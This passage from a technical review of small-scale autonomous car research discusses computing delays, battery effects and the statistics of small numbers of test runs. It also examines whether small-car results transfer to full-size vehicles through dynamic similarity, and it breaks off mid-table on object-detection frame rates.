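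Paluch and colleagues conclude that the network outperforms MPC in reality. This holds for their solver on their computer but not for MPC in general, since Siegert and colleagues ran MPC successfully on a RoboRacer car. Making the network even faster would bring little benefit, because it already took less than 4 microseconds, while Paluch's team estimated the delay in sensing and moving the wheels at 80 ms, about 20,000 times as long.

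Gupta, Wilson and Guo (2022), in *Optimizing Real-Time Performances for Timed-Loop Racing under F1TENTH*, sped up a form of MPC on a Jetson AGX Xavier by starting each new calculation before the last one finished. With two calculations running in parallel, the longest gap between commands fell from 50 to 30 ms. Adding a third made the gaps more regular. Each calculation must still run in full, so the method mainly makes commands more frequent and does less to make them more up to date. The test simulated the car's motion, so it does not show how much the driving would improve.

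Computing limits may also affect which methods researchers try on real cars. The 2024 survey by Evans and colleagues lists three studies of planners that recalculate the path while driving, and none of them used a physical car. Evans and colleagues suggest that such planners may be too complex and demanding for small computers. They also call control frequency an overlooked factor in F1TENTH research.

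### Allowing for a known delay

A controller can allow for a steady delay. MPC plans a series of future commands, so Paluch and colleagues skipped the first few and used the one planned for 80 ms later. They also trained their network to imitate this later command, which they found essential for a working controller.

Tampuu, Roosild and Uduste (2024), in *The Effects of Speed and Delays on Test-Time Performance...*, applied the same idea to imitation learning on a 1:10 DonkeyCar. They paired each training image with the driver's steering a moment later, so that the network's command would suit the car's position when the command took effect. The data was recorded 20 times a second, so shifting the steering by one record allowed for 50 ms of delay.

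To test whether training on later steering helps a network cope with delay, the car was made to wait 25, 50, 75 or 100 ms after each calculation. The driver who provided the training data had averaged about 2 metres a second. At that speed, a car travels 20 cm in 100 ms, on a track 60 to 80 cm wide. The added delay made normally trained networks drive worse, and networks trained on later steering coped better. This is useful evidence because the delay changed while the car and network stayed the same.

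The same work found that networks trained at high speed struggled at low speed, and vice versa. A fast driver turns earlier, so the right steering for a given image depends on the speed. Slowing a car down for safety can therefore make a competent network perform badly. A mismatch between training and driving speeds may also help explain why the DeepRacer network trained at the slowest speed did so poorly on the faster real car.

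But the adjustment has to match the delay. A network trained for a delay of 100 ms will steer too early when the delay is 20 ms and too late when it is 300 ms.

### Delays measured while a network was driving

*A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer, 2026) measured how much the delay varies on a moving car. The vehicle costs about $234 and has no onboard computer that could run the neural network. A camera board sends images over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer, which sends commands back. The table covers 528 images.

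| Stage | Median (ms) | 95th percentile (ms) | Longest (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera to desktop computer | 27.4 | 30.6 | 44.1 |
| Decoding the image | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Waiting for the network to start | 13.0 | 26.3 | 74.8 |
| Running the network | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Sending the command to the car | 3.4 | 65.6 | 234.6 |
| Command received to motor signal | 7.4 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| Whole path | 59.5 | 118.7 | 308.1 |

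Making the network twice as fast would shorten the typical delay by about 2%. Sending the command back to the car usually takes only 3 ms, but the longest delays at this stage are far longer than those at any other. The total delay exceeds 118 ms for one image in 20, which is once every two or three seconds on average at this car's actual rate of just under eight images a second. The 528 images cover little more than a minute of driving, so even longer delays may have gone unobserved.

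Couto and colleagues conclude that their wireless car comes within 10 ms of a wired one by comparing its 59.5 ms delay with DeepPicar's 50 ms, but the two figures cover different steps. DeepPicar's excludes the 23 ms of processing and includes the movement of the steering motor, while the newer figure includes the processing and stops at the motor signal.

Across twelve sessions, the stream of images sometimes paused, once for 1.04 seconds. During short pauses, the car kept following its last command. If no new command arrived for half a second, a watchdog timer in the car's own controller set the speed to zero. The car had no collisions in 12 minutes of operation, and nobody had to take over.

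The car drove at only 0.15 metres a second, though, so even without the watchdog it would have travelled 16 cm during the longest pause. At 1.4 metres a second, it would have travelled nearly 1.5 m. Couto and colleagues also delayed the images in a digital twin by up to 300 ms. The simulated car never left its route, but on the hardest route its average distance from the centre grew from 2.5 cm to more than 11 cm. They point out that a car moving at 0.15 metres a second travels less than 5 cm in 300 ms, and that a constant delay is easier to handle than an irregular one.

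### Physical, sensing and execution layers

Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, propose a framework that gives computing its own place in the sim-to-real gap. The paper reports no new measurements. It sorts the differences between simulation and reality into three layers:

- The physical layer covers the car's motion and its surroundings, such as tyre grip, the track surface and lighting.
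- The sensing layer, which the paper calls "cyber", covers sensor readings and the estimates the car makes from them, such as its position.
- The execution layer covers processing power, the order in which programs run, and the time they take.

The split into a perception gap and an actuation gap does not obviously cover the execution layer. Even with perfectly simulated images and tyres, a simulator would mispredict the behaviour of a car whose planner finishes too late. The layers also affect one another. On Paluch and colleagues' car, the planner took processing power from the program that estimated the car's position, so a shortage of computing could have appeared as a sensing error.

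Maghsoumi and Fallah argue that a racing car's stability often depends on the longest delays rather than the average, and that performance tends to collapse suddenly as delay grows. Their graph of such a collapse is illustrative and does not plot data. In the DeepPicarMicro simulations, performance did collapse suddenly between 60 and 80 ms of delay, while Couto and colleagues' much slower simulated car got worse gradually. Both experiments used constant delays, so neither tests whether occasional long delays matter more than the average. A direct test would compare laps with a constant delay to laps with the same average delay but occasional long pauses.

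The paper also reviews six racing studies, all with physical cars. It classes three as addressing execution explicitly and three, including those by Chisari and colleagues and Brunnbauer and colleagues, as addressing it only partly.

### Batteries

A battery's voltage falls as it drains, which makes the motor turn more slowly at a fixed throttle. Tampuu and colleagues' car could not measure its own speed, so the operator gradually raised the throttle to keep lap times steady as the battery drained and the motors heated up. This is sensible, but it means that speed control depended partly on the operator.

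In the TEACar trials, Zhang and colleagues drove the car for 30 minutes with each network, and the battery voltage fell 8%, from 12.6 to about 11.6 volts. If speed fell in proportion, a car that started at 1.4 metres a second would finish at 1.3. A slower car has more time to react, but its network may start to turn too early, as in the experiments with mismatched speeds.

This may be why Stocco and colleagues had to recharge their DonkeyCar's battery when it fell below 11.8 volts. They report that lower voltages harmed both the network's predictions and the driving. A network's arithmetic does not depend on the voltage, so a change in speed or a slower processor is a more likely cause, but they do not identify the cause. The car therefore drove the 50 normal laps on a well-charged battery. The TEACar battery would have fallen below the same limit during every 30-minute run.

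Battery level can also bias a comparison. If a team tests one controller on a full battery and then a second on the remaining charge, the second drives a slower car. Alternating the controllers from lap to lap spreads the effect across both.

### Separating the algorithm from the hardware

Hardware limits can also affect what researchers measure. In the 2021 study, the team took fewer uncertainty samples per image on the car than in simulation, which kept the car processing about 20 images a second. But running the network 16 times per image takes more computation than running it once, so the measurement itself may have affected the delay.

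*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* used a workstation in every condition. This was a good choice for comparing simulated and real sensors, but it means the results do not reflect the limits of an onboard computer. The modular system already seemed to detect obstacles too late, and a slower computer on the car might have delayed detection further.

Maghsoumi and Fallah recommend that papers report the hardware, control rates, software arrangement, processor use and range of delays. Together with the problems in the other experiments, this suggests that a report should give:

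- the computer and its power mode, and which programs ran on the car and which elsewhere, in simulation as well as in the physical test
- the network as it ran on the car, including its image size, number format and share of pruned weights, with its accuracy after compression
- the control rate the car achieved, not just the intended one (Couto and colleagues set theirs to ten images a second but got between 7.5 and 7.9)
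- the delay from the camera to the wheels, measured during driving with all the usual programs running, with the median, the 95th and 99th percentiles, the maximum and the number of cycles
- the car's speed, so that readers can convert delays into distances
- what the car did when a command was late, and how often this happened
- any allowance for delay in the controller or its training
- the battery voltage at the start and end of each run, and any changes to the throttle

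These details let a reader see that two controllers had different delays, but not how much the difference mattered. If the better controller is also the faster one, researchers can measure the effect of the delay by making that controller wait after each calculation, as Tampuu and colleagues did, until both take equally long. Any remaining advantage does not come from faster computing.

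## How much a small number of runs can show

Making two controllers equally slow removes one explanation for a difference in their driving, but the difference may still be due to chance. Physical tests on small cars often have only 3 to 10 runs per condition. With so few runs, an unreliable controller can easily complete all of them without a failure.

### What a perfect record allows

Suppose a controller has the same probability *p* of failing on every run, and the runs do not affect one another. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper confidence bound:

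*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A controller with a higher failure rate than this would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect record.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The three successful laps by Brunnbauer and colleagues' Dreamer agent are therefore compatible with a controller that fails more often than it succeeds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, uses a stricter convention, a two-sided interval that allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. After 20 successes in 20 trials, it gives 83.2% as the lowest plausible success rate, which leaves a failure rate of up to 17% instead of 14%.

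Results with some failures are just as uncertain. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists 95% intervals for every possible result in ten trials. The interval for the true success rate is 60% to 98% after nine successes and 24% to 76% after five. Telling two similar controllers apart takes far more runs. According to *Physical AI*, a team needs about 356 trials of each controller to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70%.

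These calculations assume independent runs, but consecutive laps share a battery charge, a steering calibration and the day's lighting, and each lap begins where the last one ended. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for simulated industrial robots, warns that treating consecutive jobs as independent would underestimate the uncertainty, and recommends counting whole runs instead of jobs. By that standard, 50 laps driven in one session are closer to one observation than to 50 for predicting how the car will drive on another day.

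### Comparing two conditions

Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed between two sets of runs. The end-to-end network failed in all five simulated runs of the hard scenario and in none of the five physical ones. If the setting made no difference, the five failures were equally likely to fall on any five of the ten runs. There are 252 ways to choose five runs from ten, and two of them put all the failures in one setting, so the *p*-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

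The test gives these results for three comparisons from *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*:

| System and scenario | Failures in simulation | Failures on the car | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, hard scenario | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0.008 |
| Modular, hard scenario | 0/8 | 4/8 | 0.08 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0/3 | 3/3 | 0.1 |

The first conclusion still holds after correcting for multiple comparisons. The study compared simulation with the car in six combinations of system and scenario, so a striking result was more likely to arise by chance than in a single comparison. Multiplying the *p*-value by six, a standard correction, leaves it just under 0.05.

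The result from the new room could not have been significant, because with three runs on each side the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.1. But there is other evidence that the physical failures were not due to chance alone. The same network had completed all ten physical runs in the first room, and comparing three failures in three runs with none in ten gives *p* = 0.003. The simulation results are the weaker side of the comparison, because three successes in three runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%. If the team had made 30 simulated runs and all had succeeded, the *p*-value for the new room would have been 0.0002 with no additional physical runs.

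For the modular system, the best additional evidence is the experiment that gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. Together with the original runs, it makes four groups of eight, with the simulation and the car each tested using the depth sensor and using true positions. All four failures were in one group, the physical car with its depth sensor. If all the groups had the same failure rate, the chance of all four failures landing in the same group would be 0.8%. Fisher's test also doesn't account for where failures happen. The collisions in mixed reality occurred at the same obstacle as those on the car, which would be a coincidence if they were random, although the places where the car left the road matched less well.

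The team stopped testing the physical car at its fourth success, which affects these figures slightly because the last run was bound to be a success. Leaving out that run gives a better estimate of the failure rate, four in seven, or 57%. The *p*-values for this system are also approximate.

The evidence that the car's real motion affected the results is weak. The only sign of an effect was that the modular system failed in two of eight vehicle-in-the-loop runs and in none of the full-simulation runs, a difference that is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.47). This doesn't show that motion was unimportant either, because eight runs are too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

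### Variation between trainings

Repeated runs of one network measure how reliably that network drives, but not how reliably the training method produces good networks. Training starts from random weights and involves random exploration, so the same method can produce networks that drive better or worse.

Ivanov and colleagues trained each of their 21-ray network designs three times. In the hallway with uncovered surfaces, the three smaller DDPG networks were safe in 0, 2 and 8 of ten runs. Chance variation between runs is very unlikely to explain the difference between 0 and 8 (*p* = 0.0007). A team that trained only one network could therefore have reported 0%, 20% or 80% success, depending on which one it got.

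The three networks were safe in 0%, 20% and 80% of their runs, or 10 of 30 overall. An ordinary interval for the method's success rate, calculated from those three rates, covers everything from 0% to 100%. Treating all 30 runs as independent gives an interval of 19% to 51%, which is far too narrow for a claim about the method.

If a team trains *k* networks and drives each one *m* times, the variance of the average success rate is

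*B*/*k* + *W*/(*km*)

where *B* is the variance between networks and *W* is the variance between runs of the same network. More runs per network reduce only the second term. A team that can afford 20 physical runs will therefore learn more about a training method from ten networks driven twice each than from one network driven 20 times.

The same experiment does support a comparison between the two methods. In the 2019 version, each of the six TD3 networks was safe in nine of ten uncovered runs, more than any of the six DDPG networks. If the methods were equally good, the probability of a separation this complete would be 2/924, or about 0.002. The 2020 version gives a lower count for one TD3 network, but the *p*-value is still below 0.01. The conclusion holds because the team trained twelve networks, though it applies only to this hallway and car.

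### Other cars, rooms and laboratories

A confidence interval applies only to the conditions that the runs fairly sample. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) formally assumes that each test environment is an independent random draw from the range of environments that the claim covers. Ten runs in one room give ten observations of the controller in that room, so an interval computed from them does not cover other rooms.

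In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe training robot arms by imitation to fold a shirt. One controller succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting arrangements, but after the laboratory was reorganised, it failed in all eight runs from the same arrangements (*p* = 0.002). The team could detect the change because they had matched the starting arrangements. Otherwise, they might have blamed a harder set of shirts.

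For small vehicles, the most direct evidence comes from Tani, Daniele and colleagues (2020), in *Integrated Benchmarking and Design for Reproducible and Accessible Evaluation of Robotic Agents*. They built standardised Duckietown laboratories that anyone can use remotely, with cameras to track the robots and a hardware check before each experiment. They then ran the same lane-following program under three sets of conditions:

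| Conditions | Runs | Spread in sideways position | Spread in heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot, one laboratory | 9 | 1.3 cm | 2.8° |
| Three robots, one laboratory | 3 on each | 3.4 cm | 5.2° |
| Two laboratories, Zurich and Chicago | 6 in each | 2.5 cm | 3.9° |

Tani and colleagues conclude that the variation across robots and laboratories is low, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to rebuild an experiment elsewhere. Still, the standard deviation of sideways position more than doubled, and that of heading nearly doubled, when they used three nominally identical robots instead of one. The Chicago and Zurich runs used one robot in each place, so the effect of the laboratory cannot be separated from that of the robot. They also calculated the standard deviation along the robot's path, which may mix differences between runs with wandering during a run. The program was a well-tested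 baseline that they do not describe as learned. A neural network that depends on the look of the room might vary more.

Few laboratories can attempt to repeat each other's work. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 188 of the 235 studies they reviewed, or 80%, reported no public code, data or other materials. Only seven released a dataset.

### Choosing what to measure

The number of runs a test needs also depends on how each run is scored. Counting crashes gives one yes-or-no result per run, even though the car may have made hundreds of decisions. A graded score captures more of what happened during the run. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, cites a comparison that needed 80 trials with pass-or-fail scoring but only 18 with a continuous score.

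| Measure | Main use | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes and exits from the track | Closest to safety | Near misses, which count as successes |
| Share of the track completed | How soon a failure comes | Late crashes, which score almost as well as complete laps |
| Average cross-track error | Small differences in steering | A brief, large error just before an exit |
| Lap time | Speed | Crashes, because an unfinished lap has no time |

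A precise measure is useful only if it measures what the test is meant to assess. In Chisari and colleagues' trials, lap times ranked the controllers in the same order in simulation and on the car, but time near the wall did not. For a safety test, a good graded measure is the car's smallest distance from a wall or obstacle in each run, reported alongside the crashes.

Teams should choose the main measure before the test. If they try four unrelated measures and report whichever gives *p* below 0.05, they have about a 19% chance of finding a difference between two identical controllers.

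Descriptions of failures are also useful. In one test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, two controllers moved an energy bar to a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 runs. The first usually failed because it missed or dropped the bar. The second picked it up every time, but sometimes moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. The success rates were almost the same, but a developer would need to fix different faults in each controller.

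### Simulated runs vary too

Many simulators can produce different results from the same starting conditions. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran 128 driving scenarios ten times each in CARLA, using a driving system whose own randomness they could control. In 31.3% of the scenarios, the number of safety violations changed between identical runs. At one junction, the car drove through safely in one run, got stuck in another and hit other vehicles in two more. A second simulator, MetaDrive, did not show this variation.

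Software engineers call tests like these flaky. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) traced much of the variation in CARLA to collisions and heavy load on the computer. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) name rounding errors and small differences in the timing of messages between programs as other causes.

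Estimates of how common flaky tests are vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found rates of up to 74% in some configurations. The studies used different simulators and definitions. Osikowicz and colleagues, for example, counted any change in the number of violations as flakiness, even if every run had at least one. A laboratory therefore has to measure the variation in its own simulator.

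This variation can look like a sim-to-real gap. Suppose a controller fails in 20% of runs both in simulation and on the car. With one run in each, the two results will disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, even though the simulator predicts the failure rate perfectly. This may explain some of the apparent false confidence in the 2021 DonkeyCar study.

Repeating the simulation reduces this noise but, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, does not remove errors in the simulator's model. Sorokin and colleagues show a controller that stays in its lane on a 70 m road in Udacity but leaves it on the same road in two other simulators. More runs in Udacity might only give a more precise estimate that is still wrong.

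Researchers can nevertheless get a more precise estimate from the same number of physical runs by pairing each with a simulated run. This method, called control variates, adjusts the average physical result if the paired simulated runs were easier or harder than a much larger set of simulated runs. With enough simulated runs, it multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 1 − *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between paired results. The results with corrupted images in the 2021 DonkeyCar study imply a correlation of about 0.63, so 60 paired physical runs would give about the same precision as 100 unpaired ones.

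### A sample test plan

A laboratory with two cars and two rooms could compare two training methods as follows. Several of the precautions come from Kress-Gazit and colleagues.

1. Define failure before anyone drives, for example as a wheel crossing the boundary, contact with an obstacle or a person taking over. Choose the main measure, and have someone other than the author of the definition score the runs.
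2. Train five networks with each method, changing only the random seed.
3. Mark five starting positions in each room. Drive every network once from each position with each car, which makes 20 runs per network and 200 in total. At the DonkeyCar team's average of five minutes per test, this takes about 17 hours.
4. Randomise the order of the networks and do not tell the operator which one is driving. Start every run above a fixed battery voltage.
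5. Run each network ten times from each of the ten positions in the digital twin, for a total of 1,000 simulated runs. Publish every simulated and physical result, so that readers can count both false confidence and false alarms.
6. Pick the best network and drive it for 59 new runs, spread over both cars and both rooms. This takes about five hours.

The comparison between the two methods counts each trained network as one observation. If all five networks from one method fail less often than all five from the other, *p* = 0.008. Detecting a smaller difference may require training more networks. Testing with two cars and two rooms can reveal a network that works in only one car or one room, but two of each are too few to estimate how much performance varies across cars or rooms in general.

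The last step needs new runs because the best of ten networks probably did well in the first test partly by luck. If none of the 59 runs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5% under the tested conditions. A plan that allows one failure needs 93 runs for the same bound, and the team has to choose between the two plans in advance. A bound of 1% would require 299 runs without a failure, or about 25 hours of testing.

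A team can save time by stopping early, but only with a statistical test designed for it. Checking an ordinary *p*-value after every run and stopping as soon as it falls below 0.05 produces too many false discoveries. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test that avoids this problem and needs up to 32% fewer trials.

When a run fails, it helps to find the shortest drive that reproduces the failure. Valle and colleagues did this automatically in simulation, and the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. If a small car leaves the track at a bend, the equivalent is to start it just before the bend and repeat that stretch several times.

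### What a few runs can refute

These standards don't always take away small-car testing's main advantage, its speed, because a few runs are enough for some purposes. Supporting a claim that a controller fails in at most 1% of runs takes hundreds of successful runs, but two failures in ten runs are strong evidence against it. If the claim were true, the chance of two or more failures in ten runs would be at most about 0.4%.

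A few runs can also reveal failures that nobody had thought to simulate. Ivanov and colleagues discovered this way that reflections could make cars drive into walls even when the networks controlling them had safety proofs. Ten runs have a 65% chance of revealing a fault that causes a failure in one run in ten. For a fault that appears in one run in a hundred, the chance is only 10%, so a short test without failures is weak evidence that rare faults are absent.

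Before blaming the controller for a failure, researchers have to check that a low battery or a slipped camera did not cause it. The best check is to change the suspected cause and run the test again. When the hallway team covered the shiny surfaces, a network that had crashed in all ten runs drove safely in nine of ten.

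## Whether results carry over to full-size vehicles

Covering the shiny walls showed why the small cars had crashed in the hallway, but not whether a full-size car with the same software would have crashed there too. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about a large car from a small one, and very few have tested this by driving both.

### What researchers claim for small cars

Betz and colleagues, who teach with F1TENTH, say that the car is very close to a real vehicle because it has Ackermann steering, springs and dampers, changeable tyres and a choice of rear-wheel or all-wheel drive. They are comparing it with other educational robots, and it does resemble a road car more than those do. But shared parts do not show how closely its motion matches a road car's.

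Li and colleagues call research the "ultimate goal" of small-car platforms and cite the platforms' mission statements, which are mostly about education and access. In their account, techniques mainly move from large cars to small ones, which use mature methods under simplified conditions. Full-size driving benefits indirectly, through the students and young researchers who learn on the small cars.

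*Reduced-Scale Mobile Robots for Autonomous Driving Research* (Xie, Ramezani and Levinson, 2024) reviews 134 studies that used small physical vehicles. It treats full-size tests as the most authentic kind and lists the transfer of algorithms to real vehicles as future work. It also states that testing in a physical environment ensures an experiment's "validity and reliability", but this claim is too strong unless it applies only to the small vehicle.

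Lambertenghi and colleagues are the most cautious, writing in their October 2026 review that physical driving on a scaled platform "does not by itself establish transfer to full-size vehicles". Johannes Betz is an author of both this review and the F1TENTH teaching article. The two statements are compatible, since a car can have realistic hardware even if nobody has checked whether its test results carry over.

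### Dynamic similarity

Engineers who test model ships have long had to predict a large vehicle's motion from a small one's. Two vehicles are dynamically similar if certain dimensionless (unit-free) ratios are the same for both. Their motions then differ only in scale, so a film of the small one, slowed by the right amount, would match a film of the large one.

For a car, one of the most important ratios is

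*v*² / (*gL*)

where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *L* is a length such as the distance between the axles. A bend of radius *R* requires a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*R*, and the tyres can supply at most about *μg*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction. If the bend is larger in the same proportion as the car, equal values of *v*²/(*gL*) mean that both cars need the same sideways acceleration. On equally grippy surfaces, they use the same share of their grip.

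For a full-size car to have the same sideways acceleration as a 1:10 car on a bend with ten times the radius, *v*² must be ten times as large, so its speed *v* must be √10, or about 3.16, times as large. A small car at 5 metres a second therefore corresponds to a full-size car at 15.8 metres a second, or 57 km/h. At 5 metres a second on a bend with a radius of 5 m, the small car's sideways acceleration is about half of *g*. Multiplying its speed by ten instead would put the full-size car at 180 km/h on the matching 50 m bend, which would require about five times *g*, far more than a road tyre can supply.

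These are the equivalent speeds for some of the physical trials:

| Trial | Scale | Speed of the small car (m/s) | Equivalent full-size speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samak and colleagues, parking | 1:14 | 0.26 | 3.5 km/h |
| Stocco and colleagues, DonkeyCar | 1:16 | 1.4 | 20 km/h |
| Balaji and colleagues, DeepRacer | 1:18 | 1.6 | 24 km/h |
| Ivanov and colleagues, hallway | 1:10 | 2.4 | 27 km/h |
| Chisari and colleagues, racing | 1:43 | 3 | 71 km/h |
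| Hildisch and colleagues, racing | 1:10 | 6.5 | 74 km/h |

The parking trial's speed is realistic for parking, though it looks very slow. Most of the other trials ran at speeds that correspond to driving in a town. A 1:10 car would have to drive at 9.7 metres a second to represent motorway driving at 110 km/h.

The full-size car travels ten times as far at 3.16 times the speed, so the same maneuver takes 3.16 times as long. A 50 ms delay on the small car therefore corresponds to a 158 ms delay on the full-size car. During these delays, the small car travels 25 cm and the full-size car travels 2.5 m, which is the same fraction of each car's length.

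A delay of 50 ms affects the small car more than the full-size one. On matching bends, both cars have the same sideways acceleration, so steering 50 ms late makes them drift equally far, about 6 mm at 0.5 *g*, but the small car's lane is only a tenth as wide.

A controller that tolerates a delay on a small car should therefore tolerate a longer one on a dynamically similar large car, and a failure caused by delay on the small car may not occur on the large one. For example, the model predictive controller that could not complete a lap on Paluch and colleagues' F1TENTH car produced at most ten commands a second. On a full-size car, that rate would be as frequent, relative to the car's motion, as 32 commands a second on the small car.

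The nominal scale is also only approximate. In Ivanov and colleagues' model of their 1:10 car, the axles are 0.45 m apart. A family car with 2.8 m between its axles is only 6.2 times as long by this measure, so 5 m/s would correspond to 12.5 m/s at full size, not the 15.8 m/s implied by a 1:10 scale.

### Ratios that usually fail to match

Driving a small car at the equivalent speed matches only one ratio. To behave similarly, the small and full-size cars also need the same coefficient of friction, which can vary even for one car, as it did between the tracks in Siegert and colleagues' trials. If the coefficient falls by 35%, roughly the drop on their polished floor, the car's top speed through a given bend falls by about a fifth.

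Tyre stiffness matters even when the car is well within its grip. For small slip angles, the sideways force is roughly *Cα*, where *α* is the slip angle and *C* is the cornering stiffness, here added up over all four tyres. The ratio that has to match is *CL*/(*mv*²), where *m* is the car's mass. If *v*²/(*gL*) already matches, this simplifies to

*C* / (*mg*)

or stiffness divided by weight. Suppose this is 20 per radian for a road car and 5 for a small car. In a bend that requires half of *g*, the road car's tyres slip by 1.4 degrees and the small car's by 5.7. A controller trained on the small car would then have learned to expect much more slip than the road car produces. Those two values are only an illustration. Measured comparisons are hard to find, partly because, as *DART* (2024) points out, far fewer works fit dynamic models to small cars than to full-size ones.

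Load transfer depends on the car's shape. In a steady turn, the share of the weight that moves from the inner wheels to the outer ones is

(*a*/*g*) × (*h*/*w*)

where *a* is the sideways acceleration, *h* is the height of the centre of gravity and *w* is the distance between the left and right wheels. When this share reaches one half, the inner wheels lift. On a surface with a friction coefficient of 1, a car tips over before it slides only if *h* is more than half of *w*. Most family cars are lower than this and slide first. The competitor in AWS's league reported that a real DeepRacer may roll over in a fast corner. Such a crash may say more about the height of the computer and battery on a toy chassis than about the controller.

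Steering and motor responses do not automatically scale either. The table gives full-size equivalents for some of the times from earlier trials, most of which were measured.

| Property | Scale | Time on the small car | Full-size equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and moving the wheels, as estimated by Paluch and colleagues | 1:10 | 80 ms | 253 ms |
| Camera and steering motor, Bechtel and colleagues | 1:24 | 50 ms | 245 ms |
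| Time between decisions, Balaji and colleagues | 1:18 | 67 ms | 283 ms |
| Time to make 63% of a change in speed, Ivanov and colleagues' model | 1:10 | 0.61 s | 1.9 s |

If a road car's steering or motor responds faster than the equivalent of the small car's response time, the road car is easier to control in that respect. Some small-car faults have no sensible equivalent on a road car. In the mixed-reality study, for example, the DonkeyCar's turning radius was 57% larger to the left than to the right, and a road car this uneven would need repair.

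Researchers can correct some mismatches by adding weight low on the chassis, fitting different tyres or slowing the steering in software. Matching everything at once is difficult, though, because a change such as added weight alters several ratios.

### Sensors, surroundings and consequences

Even two cars with identical ratios would differ in what they sense and in the consequences of a mistake. A camera 15 cm above a small track records the same shapes as one 1.5 m above a road ten times as wide, but beyond the edge of the track, the small car's camera may record full-size doors and chair legs. At equivalent speeds, the scenery also moves across the small car's images 3.16 times as fast, so the same exposure time produces 3.16 times as much motion blur.

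The hallway team ignored LiDAR readings beyond 5 m, which corresponds to 50 m at full size. The F1TENTH LiDAR also scans only a single horizontal plane, which is a more serious difference. A plane 12 cm above the floor corresponds to one 1.2 m above the road at full size, which would pass over kerbs, dogs and small children. This hardly matters in a hallway, because the walls look the same at every height.

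Weather and light do not scale down with the car. A raindrop covers as much of a small car's lens as of a full-size car's, and indoor lamps are a poor substitute for low sun or headlights. *Donkey Car platform for autonomous driving research* (Petrović, 2023), an early version of a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, describes outdoor trials of a DonkeyCar in Tallinn. The car drove acceptably where the path had clear edges but had trouble with changes in road surface, and rough ground drained its battery faster.

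Small-scale tests can include traffic, but trials of learned controllers rarely do. Xie and colleagues describe a 1:10 traffic environment with 50 vehicles, road signs and signals. They recommend more work on lane changes, merging, cut-ins and overtaking. They also recommend longer experiments with more randomness, and traffic that mixes self-driving vehicles with ones that people steer by remote control. Even in mixed traffic, a person may react differently when a small car cuts in than when a full-size one does.

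The consequences of a crash differ most. A full-size car with the same proportions and density as a 1:10 car has 1,000 times the mass. At the equivalent speed, the square of its speed is ten times as large, so it hits a wall with 10,000 times as much energy. The small car is therefore useful for dangerous tests. Xie and colleagues give the example of checking whether a car brakes for a pedestrian, which would put someone at risk with a full-size vehicle.

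A failure rate that is acceptable for a small car would be unacceptable on a road. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. By comparison, each network drove 50 normal laps on Stocco and colleagues' DonkeyCar track, a total of about 550 metres.

### How often researchers have compared the sizes

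Of the 235 studies in Lambertenghi and colleagues' review, 76 used full-size vehicles and nine used small vehicles or robots. Three of the nine came from one group of collaborators that includes Stocco. The review classified no study as using both small and full-size vehicles, and only one of the 235 investigated whether a small platform is a valid substitute for a full-size vehicle.

These counts understate the work on small cars in general. The reviewers searched one database for peer-reviewed papers from 2018 onwards that contained terms related to simulation and reality. They would probably have missed a paper that compared a small car directly with a large one without mentioning simulation. Their classification can also hide comparisons, since they describe a study by Samak, Samak and Krovi as working across scales but list it only under full-size vehicles.

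Researchers do not always use a small car as an intermediate step. The review lists nine studies on transferring driving policies from simulation to reality. Five used full-size vehicles, two used small ones and two used neither.

### The study of small cars as substitutes

*On the Suitability of Small-Sized Vehicles for Autonomous-Driving Research* (2025), by Petrović and Muhammad, is the only study of whether small cars can substitute for full-size ones. It appears to build on the final version of Petrović's thesis, which Muhammad supervised. The review lists frame rates and a score called whiteness among the study's measures, and the thesis uses both. In *Small-scale cars for autonomous driving research* (2023), Petrović tested a 1:16 DonkeyCar on object detection, mapping, planning and end-to-end driving, compared it with full-size cars where data were available, and concluded that small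 cars can support autonomous-driving research "at an acceptable level in comparison with real-life cars".

The object-detection test compared how many images a second each vehicle could process.

| Kind of detector | DonkeyCar | Images a second | Full-size vehicle | Images a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | YOLOv4-tiny | 0.43 | YOLOv5 | 62.5 |
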